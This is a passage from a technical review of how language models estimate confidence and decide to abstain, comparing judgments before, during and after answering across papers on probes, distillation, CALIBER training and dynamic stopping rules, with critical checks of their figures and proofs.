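The answer's log-probability is also harder to trust after a reasoning trace, because it reflects how well the answer follows from the trace, including any mistake in it. Once a model has written that Natalia sold 48 clips in April and 96 in May, it will give nearly all the probability to 144, even though the trace contains a mistake. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* offers a similar explanation for its finding that stated confidence beat log-probability in four of seven tests of reasoning models, whereas log-probability did better in every test of other models. The same effect may explain why log-probability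 did so poorly for Zhang and colleagues, who had all three models reason before answering.

Evidence is mixed on how reasoning affects a model's stated confidence, so a designer can't assume that more reasoning will fix a poor confidence estimator. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) hypothesizes that a longer trace becomes more consistent with itself, which raises the model's confidence even when the trace is wrong. Results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on logic problems in *Beyond Calibration* fit this hypothesis, since the model's confidence separated right from wrong answers less well after it solved the problems than before. But on tasks with several valid solutions, *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) reports that longer traces lowered confidence and improved calibration. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that trace length had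 almost no effect on confidence for most models, and that the direction of the effect differed between models.

### The price of a withheld answer

All six estimators waste computation, because the model has already written every answer that the system withholds. By Ni and colleagues' timings, a system that uses a probe and answers half the questions takes 0.74 seconds for each answer it delivers, twice the time needed to generate one. If it uses agreement among ten samples instead, it takes about 6.5 seconds. For a reasoning model, a withheld answer can waste thousands of tokens. The user also has to wait for the full answer, because the system can't display text that it may later withhold.

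For some tasks, a check outside the model can replace the confidence estimate. A program can substitute a solution back into an equation or run code against tests. A second language model that grades answers, like the verifiers Cobbe and colleagues trained, still only estimates confidence, because it can be wrong in the same ways.

With a perfect check, selective accuracy is 100 percent and coverage equals base accuracy. Errors no longer trade off against coverage, so only the computation spent on failed attempts remains to be improved. A model that is right a quarter of the time needs four attempts on average for each verified answer, and on a problem it can never solve, it will continue until it reaches a limit. Stopping early can reduce this computation, but it can't make the delivered answers more accurate. Real checks are often weaker. A program that passes ten tests may fail on an eleventh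 input, and checking what the drug sotorasib targets requires a trustworthy source to look it up in.

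## The same questions judged before and after answering

Pre-generation and post-generation methods are hard to compare because their results usually come from different papers, with different models and questions. A few studies have tested both kinds of method on the same questions. The broadest comparison is in Kale (2026), *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, which used nine datasets, three each for facts, logic and mathematics.

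Two closed models and five open ones first estimated their chance of success as a percentage, under instructions not to solve the problem. They then answered at temperature zero and estimated the chance that this answer was right. Kale also trained probes on the open models' activations at both points. The test sets are more balanced than ordinary ones, because Kale chose questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65 percent of a set. The AUROCs before and after answering were:

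| Domain | GPT-5.4, stated | Claude Sonnet 4.6, stated | Five open models, stated | Five open models, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.57 → 0.61 | 0.66 → 0.70 | 0.61 → 0.66 | 0.696 → 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.77 → 0.70 | 0.56 → 0.59 | 0.628 → 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.50 → 0.79 | 0.59 → 0.62 | 0.634 → 0.668 |

Judging after the answer helped in every case except Claude on logic, but mostly by 0.06 or less. Where it helped most depends on the measure of confidence. The closed models' stated confidence improved most on mathematics, almost entirely because Claude's rose from chance to 0.79. In the open models, stated confidence improved most on facts, while probes improved most on logic and least on mathematics. After a logic question, the open models' activations apparently contain much information about whether the answer is correct that their stated percentages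 do not reflect. Outside researchers cannot check this in the closed models because they have no access to the activations.

### An early predictor trained on later scores

Kale then tried to get some of the benefit of the later score without waiting for an answer. The method, called future confidence distillation, has three steps:

1. Train a probe on activations from after the answer, using the usual right and wrong marks.
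2. Use that probe to give each training question a probability of being right, such as 0.85.
3. Train a second predictor on activations from before the answer to output the same 0.85, by minimising the squared difference.

Only the second predictor runs in use. It has the same input as an ordinary pre-generation probe, so any improvement must come from better training, plausibly because probabilities are more informative targets than right-or-wrong marks. A lucky guess and a well-known fact are both marked "right", but the later probe might score them 0.55 and 0.95.

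The distilled predictor's AUROC was 0.731 on facts, 0.696 on logic and 0.652 on mathematics. Kale reports that it closed 66, 59 and 32 percent of the gap between the early and late probes, but the average AUROCs give 58, 72 and 53 percent. For logic, (0.696 − 0.628) / (0.722 − 0.628) is 72 percent. Kale may have calculated a percentage for each model and averaged those. Either way, part of the apparent advantage of seeing the answer came from poor training of the early probe.

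Distillation also lowered calibration error, from 0.30 to 0.26 with 25 training examples and from 0.23 to 0.19 with 500. The figure of 25 is somewhat misleading, because the later probe that supplied the targets was trained on the full training set, so a developer would still have to generate and mark answers for that whole set.

The predictor transferred to new datasets within a domain. With 500 examples, its calibration error there was 0.27, compared with 0.31 for an ordinary early probe. It failed to transfer across domains, where its calibration error was between 0.56 and 0.63 and it beat the ordinary probe at only three of seven training sizes. On test sets this balanced, a program that always answered "50 percent" would have a calibration error of at most 0.15.

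### Two estimates with different targets

In their work on the CALIBER training method, Finlay and colleagues argue that early estimates should be trained on the share of attempts that succeed, and late estimates on whether the specific attempt succeeded.

Training on the wrong target does more damage to an estimate made after the answer than to one made before it. Suppose a model solves a problem in seven of ten attempts. If the early estimate is trained on single attempts, its targets are seven ones and three zeros. Their average of 0.7 is correct, but each target is noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.46. Averaging over 32 attempts, as Finlay and colleagues do, reduces that to 0.08. But if the late estimate is trained on the success rate, its target is 0.7 for all ten attempts, including the three that failed. More data does not fix this, because the training rewards the model for scoring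 a failed attempt the same as a successful one, even when it could have noticed the mistake.

A CALIBER model states its confidence before reasoning and again after answering. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and penalises each confidence estimate by its squared distance from its own target. The early estimate has to be trained alone at first. Otherwise, the other rewards, which vary more between attempts, overwhelm its training signal, and the model ends up using only a handful of values for it.

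Finlay and colleagues compared the late estimate with simplified versions of methods that state confidence only once. On mathematics problems like those in training, the 7-billion-parameter CALIBER model had a calibration error of 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best alternative, and a slightly higher AUROC (0.806 against 0.793). It solved 78.0 percent of the problems, while a model trained only to be correct solved 78.9 percent. The 30-billion-parameter CALIBER model also had the lowest calibration error, 0.022, but an alternative ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.811 against 0.797.

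One alternative at that larger size, which stated its confidence only before reasoning, had a calibration error of 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.508. It gave nearly every problem the same confidence, which happened to match its overall accuracy. The uniform confidence is probably due more to the collapse in training than to any limit on what can be predicted from the prompt.

Finlay and colleagues tested the choice of targets by swapping them, training the early estimate on single attempts and the late one on success rates. On three sets of questions unlike the training problems, calibration error rose at both model sizes, for example from 0.11 to 0.26 for the larger model on TriviaQA. But AUROC changed by less than 0.03 on these sets, and in two of the six comparisons the swapped version ranked answers better. On mathematics, however, the larger model's AUROC fell from 0.797 to 0.739. The choice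 of target seems to matter more for the values of the scores than for their order, and only the order affects selective accuracy at matched coverage.

The CALIBER paper reports average confidence before and after reasoning, but gives no AUROC for the early estimate. On mathematics, the smaller model's average confidence was 0.16 higher for right answers than for wrong ones before reasoning and 0.29 higher afterwards. In the larger model, the difference grew from 0.02 to 0.22. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the larger model got 5 percent right. Its average confidence before reasoning was 0.88 for both right and wrong answers. Afterwards, it was 0.53 for right answers and 0.44 for wrong ones.

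One problem asks how many people each flu patient infects per round if 196 people have caught it after two rounds. The correct answer is 13. The smaller model started with a confidence of 0.80. It set up the wrong equation and found no whole number that solved it, which was evidence of a mistake. It then guessed 14 and lowered its confidence to 0.30.

Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, tested the argument about targets on probes. They trained probes for five models with either a right-or-wrong mark for a single answer or the error rate over ten samples. Averaging their results over the five models gives these AUROCs before and after the answer:

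| Dataset | Trained on single marks | Trained on error rates |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.75 → 0.81 | 0.78 → 0.82 |
| Natural Questions | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.73 → 0.73 |
| HotpotQA | 0.62 → 0.70 | 0.65 → 0.72 |

Using error rates helped the early probes more than the late ones, as the argument predicts, and almost closed the gap between them on Natural Questions. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the early probe did better than the late one on that dataset, at 0.82 against 0.77. The gap remained widest on HotpotQA, where answering requires combining several facts. All five models have fewer than ten billion parameters.

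### Sampled answers and unfamiliar questions

Ni and colleagues found a larger gap when they trained two versions of their probe on Qwen3-8B, one for the prompt and one for the finished response. AUROC rose from 0.785 before answering to 0.884 after on mathematics, and from 0.650 to 0.725 on factual questions. Mathematics had the larger gap here, but the smallest gap for probes in Kale's results.

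Sampling may explain much of the difference. Kale used temperature zero, so each question had one answer. Ni and colleagues sampled at 0.7 and took ten answers to each problem in four of their five mathematics tests. A score computed before answering is the same for all ten. The two versions also had different training targets, and Ni and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the response.

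The probes were trained only on mathematics, and the early probe transferred worse to factual questions. Its calibration error on them was 0.268, compared with 0.104 for the late probe.

*Beyond Calibration*, also by Kale, tests GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Marathi, an Indian language. Translating English questions into Marathi changed calibration error by at most about 0.05. The models did much worse on 201 questions that native speakers wrote about local news. On these, AUROC rose from 0.52 before answering to 0.58 after for GPT-5.4, and from 0.56 to 0.62 for Claude. The gains were at least as large as on English trivia, but the scores given after answering were still poor at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

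The English results in this study are not independent evidence, since their AUROCs match those in Kale's other paper to two decimal places in all three domains. Yet the two papers name different mathematics tests, so it is unclear which problems produced Claude's rise from 0.50 to 0.79. Their calibration results for Claude on logic also differ. Both papers report an error of 0.34 before answering, but one reports 0.27 afterward and the other 0.47.

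### When seeing the answer does not help

A model's confidence in a wrong answer can stay high after it has answered. In *Beyond Calibration*, annotators sorted 200 wrong answers by cause. Average confidence was highest for answers with invented facts, at 0.84 before answering and 0.76 after, and lowest for those with faulty reasoning. A confidence score taken after answering may therefore catch faulty reasoning more easily than invented facts.

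With coding agents, Kaddour and colleagues found no benefit from waiting. They gave 100 software tasks to agents built on three models, and asked a second agent built on the same model for the chance of success. Before the attempt, the second agent could read the code but not run it. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch:

| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after, when told to look for bugs |
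|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

The differences aren't statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that early estimates are better. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the agent initially estimated a 45 percent chance of success because it was unsure of the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewer thought the finished patch was sound and estimated 82 percent, but the patch failed. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs seemed to help with two of the models, so a late judgement may depend on what the reviewer is asked to do.

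*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tests agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings. All eight models judged the outcome more accurately afterwards than beforehand, which is the more usual result, but their calibration error was still between 9 and 35 percent.

### What waiting costs

Kale reports that judging after the answer takes 2.2 to 2.5 times the resources of judging before it. Ni and colleagues measured a far larger difference on mathematics. Scoring before the answer took 25 to 44 milliseconds on average, depending on the test, while scoring after it took 58 to 230 seconds, roughly 1,500 to 5,300 times as long. They ran one question at a time and timed only eight per test. Longer answers add to the work of scoring afterward but not beforehand, so ratios like these do not carry over from one system to another.

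They also overstate how much time an abstaining system saves, because the system still has to write the answers it gives. On MATH500, one of the tests, an early score took 0.04 seconds and a late one took 58.5, nearly all of it spent writing the answer. A system that judges early and answers half the questions needs about 0.04 + 0.5 × 58.5 = 29.3 seconds per question, half as much as one that judges late. If it answers 90 percent of them, it saves only a tenth. The share of time saved is generally close to the abstention rate, or somewhat more if the questions it declines would have had longer answers than average.

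The full ratio applies when the system can act on the score without writing its own answer, for example by passing the question to another model. *Beyond Calibration* notes that if the system has to produce an answer anyway, a late estimate adds only one query.

### From AUROC to selective accuracy

Kale reports AUROC but not selective accuracy, and an AUROC gap has no fixed value in percentage points. To see how much it can vary, suppose that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. AUROC then determines how far apart the curves are. For the logic probes, with AUROCs of 0.628 and 0.722, the selective accuracy would be:

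| Base accuracy | Coverage | Judged before | Judged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 59% | 66% |
| 50% | 10% | 70% | 82% |
| 90% | 50% | 93.2% | 95.5% |

The same gap makes a difference of about 7 points in the top row, 13 in the middle and 2 at the bottom. As the bottom row illustrates, Kale's balanced test sets have many more errors than a strong model would make on ordinary questions. Even in that row, judging after answering would cut the error rate by a third, from 6.8 to 4.5 percent.

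Real scores need not follow bell curves, and the estimator with the higher AUROC can have lower selective accuracy at the coverage a designer wants. Suppose a model gets five of ten questions right. An early score ranks three right answers first, then the five wrong ones, then the other two right ones, so its AUROC is 0.60. A late score ranks one wrong answer first, then the five right ones, then the other four wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.80. If the system answers six questions, selective accuracy is 83 percent with the late score and 50 percent with the early one. If it answers only three, selective accuracy is 67 percent with the late score and 100 percent with the early one.

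## Deciding while the answer is being written, with tests on mathematics

Davidov and colleagues use a rule they call dynamic value-thresholding to decide whether to abstain while the model is answering. At every token, a probe estimates how likely the model is to end with a right answer, and the system stops as soon as the estimate falls below the value of abstaining. The rule is meant to catch mistakes that a score computed from the prompt would miss, and to save some of the computation needed to finish an answer before scoring it.

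### The reward for abstaining

In their framework, a finished answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and abstaining earns a fixed reward, r, which stands for the usefulness of the fallback. The reward might be 0.8 if a reliable expert takes over, and close to 0 if the user only sees a refusal. With an abstention rate of α and a selective accuracy of S, the average reward is

J = α × r + (1 − α) × S

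For the ten ranked answers from earlier sections, whether to abstain depends on r. At half coverage, selective accuracy is 80 percent, so with r at 0.3 the average reward is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55. Answering all ten questions gives 0.60, so abstaining on half of them is a mistake. With r at 0.5, abstaining on half is worthwhile because it raises the average reward to 0.65.

The identity for base accuracy explains the difference. If A is base accuracy and W is the accuracy of the withheld answers, then

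J − A = α × (r − W)

Abstaining is better than answering when the withheld answers would have been right less often than r. In the example, this rate, W, is 0.4, so abstaining is better at the larger value of r but not at the smaller.

Davidov's group defines the value of the text so far as the chance that the final answer will be right, given that text and the prompt. Their rule is to abstain the first time this value drops below r. The full framework comes from reinforcement learning and includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, but they set the penalty to zero in their experiments, and the formulas here omit it.

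### Training a score for every token

Nobody can observe the value directly, because each attempt ends either right or wrong. Davidov and colleagues train the probe as usual, on answers marked 1 or 0, but they use the last layer's activations at every position from the end of the prompt onward. Every position in a trace gets the mark y of the trace's final answer. If v is the probe's score at a position, training minimises −y log v − (1 − y) log(1 − v), summed over all positions.

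If a model's answer to the clip question ends in 144, every position gets a 0, including those before the mistake. Suppose ten attempts start with the same words and seven end correctly. Those words get seven 1s and three 0s, so the average loss is −0.7 log v − 0.3 log(1 − v). It is lowest where 0.7 / v = 0.3 / (1 − v), which gives v = 0.7, the share of attempts that succeed.

Long stretches of text almost never repeat exactly, so the probe has to generalise from traces with similar activations. The proof that this training recovers the true value assumes that some setting of the probe's weights represents that value perfectly.

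### What the rule provably improves on

The theorems assume that the system knows the true value at every token. If it does, the rule never earns less than answering everything, and it earns more if it ever abstains. This follows from the formula for J − A, because each trace's chance of success was below r when the rule stopped it, so W, the average of those chances, is also below r.

The dynamic rule also does at least as well as a single check on the prompt. Its first check comes before the first token and gives the same decision as the prompt check, but the rule can also stop a trace that starts well and goes wrong later.

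A single check at a later token, k, is harder to beat. The dynamic rule might stop a trace at token 10 that would have recovered by token 20. Davidov and colleagues call the resulting loss the expected recovery surplus and prove that

J(dynamic) ≥ J(single check at k) − recovery surplus

The surplus is calculated by letting the traces that the dynamic rule stops before token k continue to k. Each of these traces contributes the amount by which its value at k exceeds r, or 0 if the value is below r. The surplus is the sum of these contributions divided by the number of all traces. It is zero if traces that fall below r never get back above it by token k. The theorem guarantees that the dynamic rule is at least as good as the later check only when the surplus is zero.

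### When waiting one step is better

Suppose r is 0.30 and the value is 0.28, so the rule stops. The model is about to choose a method for solving the problem, which will move the value to 0.9 with probability 0.3 or to 0.014 with probability 0.7. The average is still 0.28, but the system could make a better decision one step later:

| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Finish the answer whatever happens | 0.28 |
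| Stop now, as the rule does | 0.30 |
| Wait one step, then stop if the value is below 0.30 | 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.48 |

The rule loses 0.18 because it compares stopping now only with finishing the answer, and ignores the possibility of stopping later. The theorem about single checks still holds. Here the recovery surplus is 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.18, which equals the gap between the two policies, and the paper calls this surplus the "option value of waiting".

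The example does contradict another claim in the paper. Davidov and colleagues state, with a proof in Appendix B.1, that their rule meets a condition they derive for any optimal rule. An optimal rule must abstain exactly when the expected reward from continuing, with the option to abstain later, is below r. In the example that reward is 0.48, so an optimal rule would continue.

The proof sets the value of the next state to zero because the system has already abstained. But the condition concerns what would happen if the system wrote another token instead, and the next state would then be worth at least 0.30, so the claim is false in general. The comparisons with answering everything and with single checks are unaffected because they have separate proofs.

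Proposition 4.7, which states that the rule is optimal among all abstention rules, also remains true, because it assumes a base model that already earns the highest possible reward. Such a model writes only the best continuations, so its value never changes as it writes and cannot jump from 0.28 to 0.9. If answers are either right or wrong, its value is 1 when a right answer is possible and 0 otherwise. The rule would then stop at the prompt or not at all, so the proposition has little bearing on real models, whose value changes as they write.

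Other researchers have proposed rules that include the option to wait. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) compares the cost of passing a question on now with the expected cost of generating more and then acting optimally. *OS-Pruner* (2026) makes a similar comparison to decide when a model should stop reasoning and answer. It proves that even the best fixed threshold on the probability of being correct can lose an arbitrarily large amount of value. Two partial solutions with the same chance of being right may need different decisions if only one has promising ways to continue.

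### Why the reward needs a price for tokens

The formula for J does not penalize computation. A system with access to the true value loses nothing by waiting, because it can still abstain and receive r at the next token. The best policy under J is therefore to write the whole answer and then judge it. In the example, a perfect judge of the finished answer would score 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.30, or about 0.50, which is more than any earlier decision would score.

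Stopping early makes sense only if generating tokens carries a penalty. If the penalty for the next step in the example is 0.01, the system should wait, and it should stop at once only if the penalty is more than 0.18. Davidov and colleagues use r to control both accuracy and token savings, so the rule can't distinguish a short step that would resolve the uncertainty from a long stretch of text that would add little.

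Another of their theorems gives an upper bound on the gain in reward. If a single token never changes the value by more than L, and the rule never stops at the prompt, the gain over answering everything is at most α × L, where α is the fraction of traces the rule stops. This is because the value was still at least r one token before the stop, so it is at most L below r when the rule acts. If the rule stops half of all traces and L is 0.02, the gain is at most 0.01. When the value falls slowly, most of the benefit of stopping comes from saving tokens.

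Recovery is also unavoidable among traces that still have a chance of ending correctly. Traces with a true value of 0.28 end correctly 28 percent of the time, and when they do, their value must first rise back above r. The no-recovery condition can therefore hold for a single check near the end of the answer only if every trace the rule stops has no chance of ending correctly. The condition is less demanding for an early check, such as one at token 20.

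A model's chance of recovering from a mistake may depend on how far its reasoning has progressed. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) calls low confidence ambiguous, because the model may be exploring and may still find the solution. But *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that once a trace is very long, further deliberation is unlikely to reverse an earlier error. A confidence threshold that rises as the trace gets longer would suit both findings better than a constant one.

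### Results on two mathematics datasets

Davidov and colleagues tested the rule on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with about 4 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has a base accuracy of 88 percent on GSM8K and 43 percent on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Phi-3-mini has a base accuracy of 87 percent on GSM8K and 16 percent on OlympiadBench.

The baselines use three estimators: a probe, the yes/no question, and a model fine-tuned with answer and abstain tokens. The baselines apply each one either at the prompt or at one fixed token, the 20th on GSM8K and the 100th on OlympiadBench. The researchers retrained the probe and the fine-tuned model specifically for the fixed token.

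To reach a chosen abstention rate, they set the threshold so that the lowest score falls below it in that share of traces. This ranks traces by their lowest score. A trace with scores of 0.8, 0.25 and 0.95 therefore ranks below one with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.35, although it ends with a much higher score.

| Model and dataset | Base accuracy | Abstention rate | Best fixed-token baseline | Dynamic rule |
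|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, OlympiadBench | 16% | 90% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OlympiadBench | 43% | 90% | 75% | 91% |
| Phi-3-mini, GSM8K | 87% | 70% | 87.1% | 97.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM8K | 88% | 70% | 88.5% | 99.0% |

The last two columns give selective accuracy. Deciding from the prompt reached at best 34 percent for Phi-3-mini on OlympiadBench and 69 percent for Qwen. The dynamic rule beat every baseline at every abstention rate for both models on both datasets.

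Phi-3-mini would get about 160 of 1,000 OlympiadBench problems right if it answered them all. If it answered only 100, it would get 64 right with the dynamic rule and 34 with the best baseline. At such low coverage, the dynamic rule would also withhold about 96 right answers.

The gains are smaller when the system rarely abstains. At an abstention rate of 10 percent on GSM8K, selective accuracy is 92 percent for both models, while a perfect selector would reach 97 or 98 percent. The identity for base accuracy implies that roughly half of the withheld answers would have been right. This is still far better than random abstention, for which the share would be nearly nine in ten.

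The rule saves fewer tokens than a probe on the prompt because the model writes part of an answer before the rule stops it. It keeps 63 to 86 percent of the prompt probe's savings at a 10 percent abstention rate, and 92 to 95 percent at a 90 percent rate. If the rejected questions have answers of typical length, the rule would save 6 to 9 percent of all tokens at the 10 percent rate and 83 to 86 percent at the 90 percent rate. On GSM8K, at abstention rates of 60 to 80 percent, it stops after a mean of 16 to 34 tokens and a median of 9 to 14.

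The researchers also compared average rewards. The probe's scores are not exact probabilities, so a threshold of 0.3 does not correspond to an r of 0.3, and they fitted a curve to convert scores into observed success rates. The dynamic rule earned the highest estimated reward at every r they could estimate, in line with the theorems, though the comparison depends on the fitted curve.

A probe trained on one dataset also worked on the other. The GSM8K probe did almost as well on OlympiadBench as a probe trained there, and the OlympiadBench probe lost slightly more when tested on GSM8K. Both beat all the baselines. By contrast, in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's prompt activations for GSM8K was barely better than chance on MATH. Activations from partly written solutions may transfer better than activations from the prompt, but the experiments also used different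 models, which could also explain the gap.

In another test, Davidov and colleagues added random noise to the scores. On GSM8K, noise as large as the normal spread of the traces' lowest scores lowered selective accuracy by about 1 to 2 percent, and twice as much noise lowered it by 7 to 9 percent. The effect was larger on OlympiadBench, but the rule still did better than answering everything at each noise level they tried. Random noise is a mild test, however, because it doesn't reproduce the repeated errors of a probe that is confidently wrong about a whole type of problem.

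### What the baselines leave out

The baselines use only the prompt or the first 20 or 100 tokens, never the finished answer. The dynamic rule gives an answer only if the score stays above the threshold through the last token, so it has used the whole trace for every answer the user receives. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain comes from checking at every token and how much from checking late. A natural test would be to apply the same probe once, at the end of each answer.

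Davidov and colleagues say they study tasks where a program can check the answer, so the challenge is to find errors before the model generates the full trace. But a program can check GSM8K answers only against the dataset's solutions, which a deployed system would not have.

A rough calculation suggests that judging finished answers would be competitive with the dynamic rule. If scores follow the bell curves used in the previous section, the OlympiadBench results at 90 percent abstention correspond to AUROCs of about 0.85 for Phi-3-mini and 0.83 for Qwen. Ni and colleagues got an average of 0.87 with an ordinary probe on finished mathematics answers, but their model and questions were different, so the figures don't establish which method is more accurate. The dynamic rule would still use fewer tokens.

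The existing baselines may also be weaker than necessary. With Qwen on GSM8K, the best fixed-token method reached a selective accuracy of 88.5 percent after withholding 70 percent of the answers, hardly better than withholding at random. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, a simple probe on the prompt had an AUROC of 0.78 with the same model family and dataset. Under the bell-curve assumption, that would give a selective accuracy of about 97 percent at the same coverage. The probe's label was the majority of five answers, which is easier to predict than a single answer, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

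Training may be part of the reason, because the dynamic probe learned from every position in a trace, while the prompt probe learned from only one per trace with the same training settings. Using the dynamic probe's score at the prompt, or at token 20, would show whether the position or the training made the difference.

Length could help the dynamic rule as well. The lowest of 500 scores tends to be lower than the lowest of 100, so ranking by the lowest score favours short traces. Wrong traces also tend to be longer than right ones. In *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, correct traces averaged 12,000 tokens and incorrect ones more than 25,000. Comparing the rule with a baseline that abstains once an answer exceeds a certain length would show how much of the gain comes from length alone.

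Davidov and colleagues acknowledge that the positions 20 and 100 were arbitrary. They argue that this favors their rule, since no single position suits every dataset, model and abstention rate. However, a designer could choose the best of several positions on validation data, and the experiments do not include a baseline chosen that way.

The spread across the five random seeds shows how much the results vary when the researchers retrain the probe, but not how much they would vary with other problems. If a system answered 100 problems and got 64 right, the 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 54 to 73 percent. Both models are small, date from 2024, and write solutions of at most a few thousand tokens, so the results may not carry over to current reasoning models, which write far more and often revise their work.

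### Probing at set points in the trace

Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, measured more directly how much a partly written solution adds. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B at the prompt and after each further tenth of the solution. The three datasets contain algebra questions with answer options (AQuA), Chinese school exercises (Cn-k12) and Olympiad problems. The models answered at temperature zero, and the researchers picked questions so that half of the answers were right, which makes 50 percent the score for guessing. The probes' accuracy was:

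| Model and dataset | Before the solution | Halfway through | After the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA | 60.0% | 60.1% | 69.4% |
| Llama, Cn-k12 | 69.1% | 67.2% | 70.9% |
| Llama, Olympiad | 76.4% | 76.5% | 75.9% |
| Mistral, AQuA | 64.7% | 65.1% | 80.2% |
| Mistral, Cn-k12 | 67.1% | 67.8% | 71.4% |
| Mistral, Olympiad | 71.8% | 74.2% | 75.9% |

Seeing half the solution barely improved the probes in five of the six cases. The largest rise was for the Mistral probe on AQuA, from 67.4 percent with nine tenths of the solution to 80.2 percent with all of it. Mistral's failed solutions often ended with a remark that none of the options seemed to fit, and a text classifier without access to the activations also reached 71.8 percent in that case.

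These results fit poorly with the large gains of the dynamic rule. Davidov and colleagues suggest that signs of failure appear at different points in different traces, so a check at one fixed point would miss some of them. But a probe nine-tenths of the way through should catch both a trace that goes visibly wrong after a fifth of the solution and one that does so after two thirds, unless the activations no longer reflect the earlier signs by then. The dynamic rule avoids this problem because a single low score is enough to stop the trace.

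The measures also differ, since Afzal's team reports accuracy over all questions, while the dynamic rule's largest gains are on the most confident tenth. The team's test also uses information that a deployed system lacks, because nobody knows where the halfway point is until the model has finished. Some of the labels came from GPT-4o mini, which agreed with human graders on 91 to 95 percent of answers, and its grading errors limit the accuracy any probe can reach.

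Afzal and colleagues then interrupted Llama partway through its solutions and told it to answer at once. On the Olympiad problems, 22 of 100 answers were right when half the solution was written, and 33 were right when 99 percent was written. A partial solution can therefore contain signs of eventual success before it yields a usable answer.

### Stopping because the answer is ready

Most work on early stopping in reasoning models has the opposite purpose from abstention. The system stops when the model seems to have the answer, and gives that answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied models that often reach an answer and then go on checking it. They split each trace wherever a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively" signalled a new attempt, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash find and grade the intermediate answer in each part. They then trained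 a probe to predict from the model's activations whether each answer was right.

Stopping an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning at the first intermediate answer that scored above 0.85 reduced the tokens it wrote by 24 percent. Accuracy on MATH was 88.2 percent, compared with 88.6 percent for full traces. A threshold of 0.9 reduced tokens by 19 percent with no loss of accuracy.

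The savings come mainly from questions the model gets right. If it never reaches a confident answer, the rule never triggers and the model keeps writing. Davidov's group objects that a model may later change a correct intermediate answer to a wrong one. This matters for abstention, which depends on the outcome of the complete trace, but not for this method, which returns the intermediate answer itself.

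Zhang, Chen and colleagues' probe could partly predict whether an intermediate answer would be correct before the model had written it. Its accuracy was 65 percent a tenth of the way to the answer, 69 percent halfway and 79 percent at the answer. Most of the improvement came late, as it did for Mistral on AQuA. Probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH but badly from mathematics to logic puzzles, where the one trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.56. A probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.76 on AIME but a calibration error of 0.28, so a threshold chosen on MATH could behave quite differently there.

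Later tests on reasoning models are less encouraging. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared ten early-stopping methods on five models, including GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort, and found that none was consistently best. They recorded each full trace once and replayed it to test every method on the same text, and they counted the tokens spent on checking. With GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics and science, full reasoning got 82.4 percent right. A method based on the probabilities of short trial answers got 77.3 percent, and the two methods that the researchers retrained on the model's activations got 66.1 and 45.0 percent.

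All ten methods stop in order to answer, so the audit doesn't test abstention. Still, the trained methods' weak results suggest that a probe that works on short solutions may not work on long ones. Nguyen and colleagues also measured how often a later answer was wrong after an earlier one had been right. For GPT-OSS-20B, the rate was under 1 percent on the 2026 AIME but 13 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Random sampling causes some of these reversals, but in tests at randomly chosen stopping points there were more than sampling alone would explain.

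### Stopping because the trace seems hopeless

In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) use a method closer to the dynamic rule and test it on larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics and science questions. Their system has an upper threshold for answering early and a lower one for giving up. At each paragraph break, it can ask the model for an answer and use the confidence in that answer as the score.

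The lower threshold rises with the number of tokens, along an S-shaped curve, so the model has to become more confident to continue. A constant threshold would catch only traces in which confidence falls, and would miss the many hopeless traces in which the model stays uncertain. The threshold starts low because the model may still be exploring early in the trace.

The lower threshold helps more when more of the problems are beyond the model. Wang and colleagues mixed AIME and GPQA-Diamond questions in different proportions and tested Qwen3-8B on them. When the model could solve three quarters of the questions, adding the lower threshold to the upper one made little difference. When it could solve half or a quarter of them, many traces ran to the token limit with the upper threshold alone, and adding the lower one gave similar accuracy with fewer tokens.

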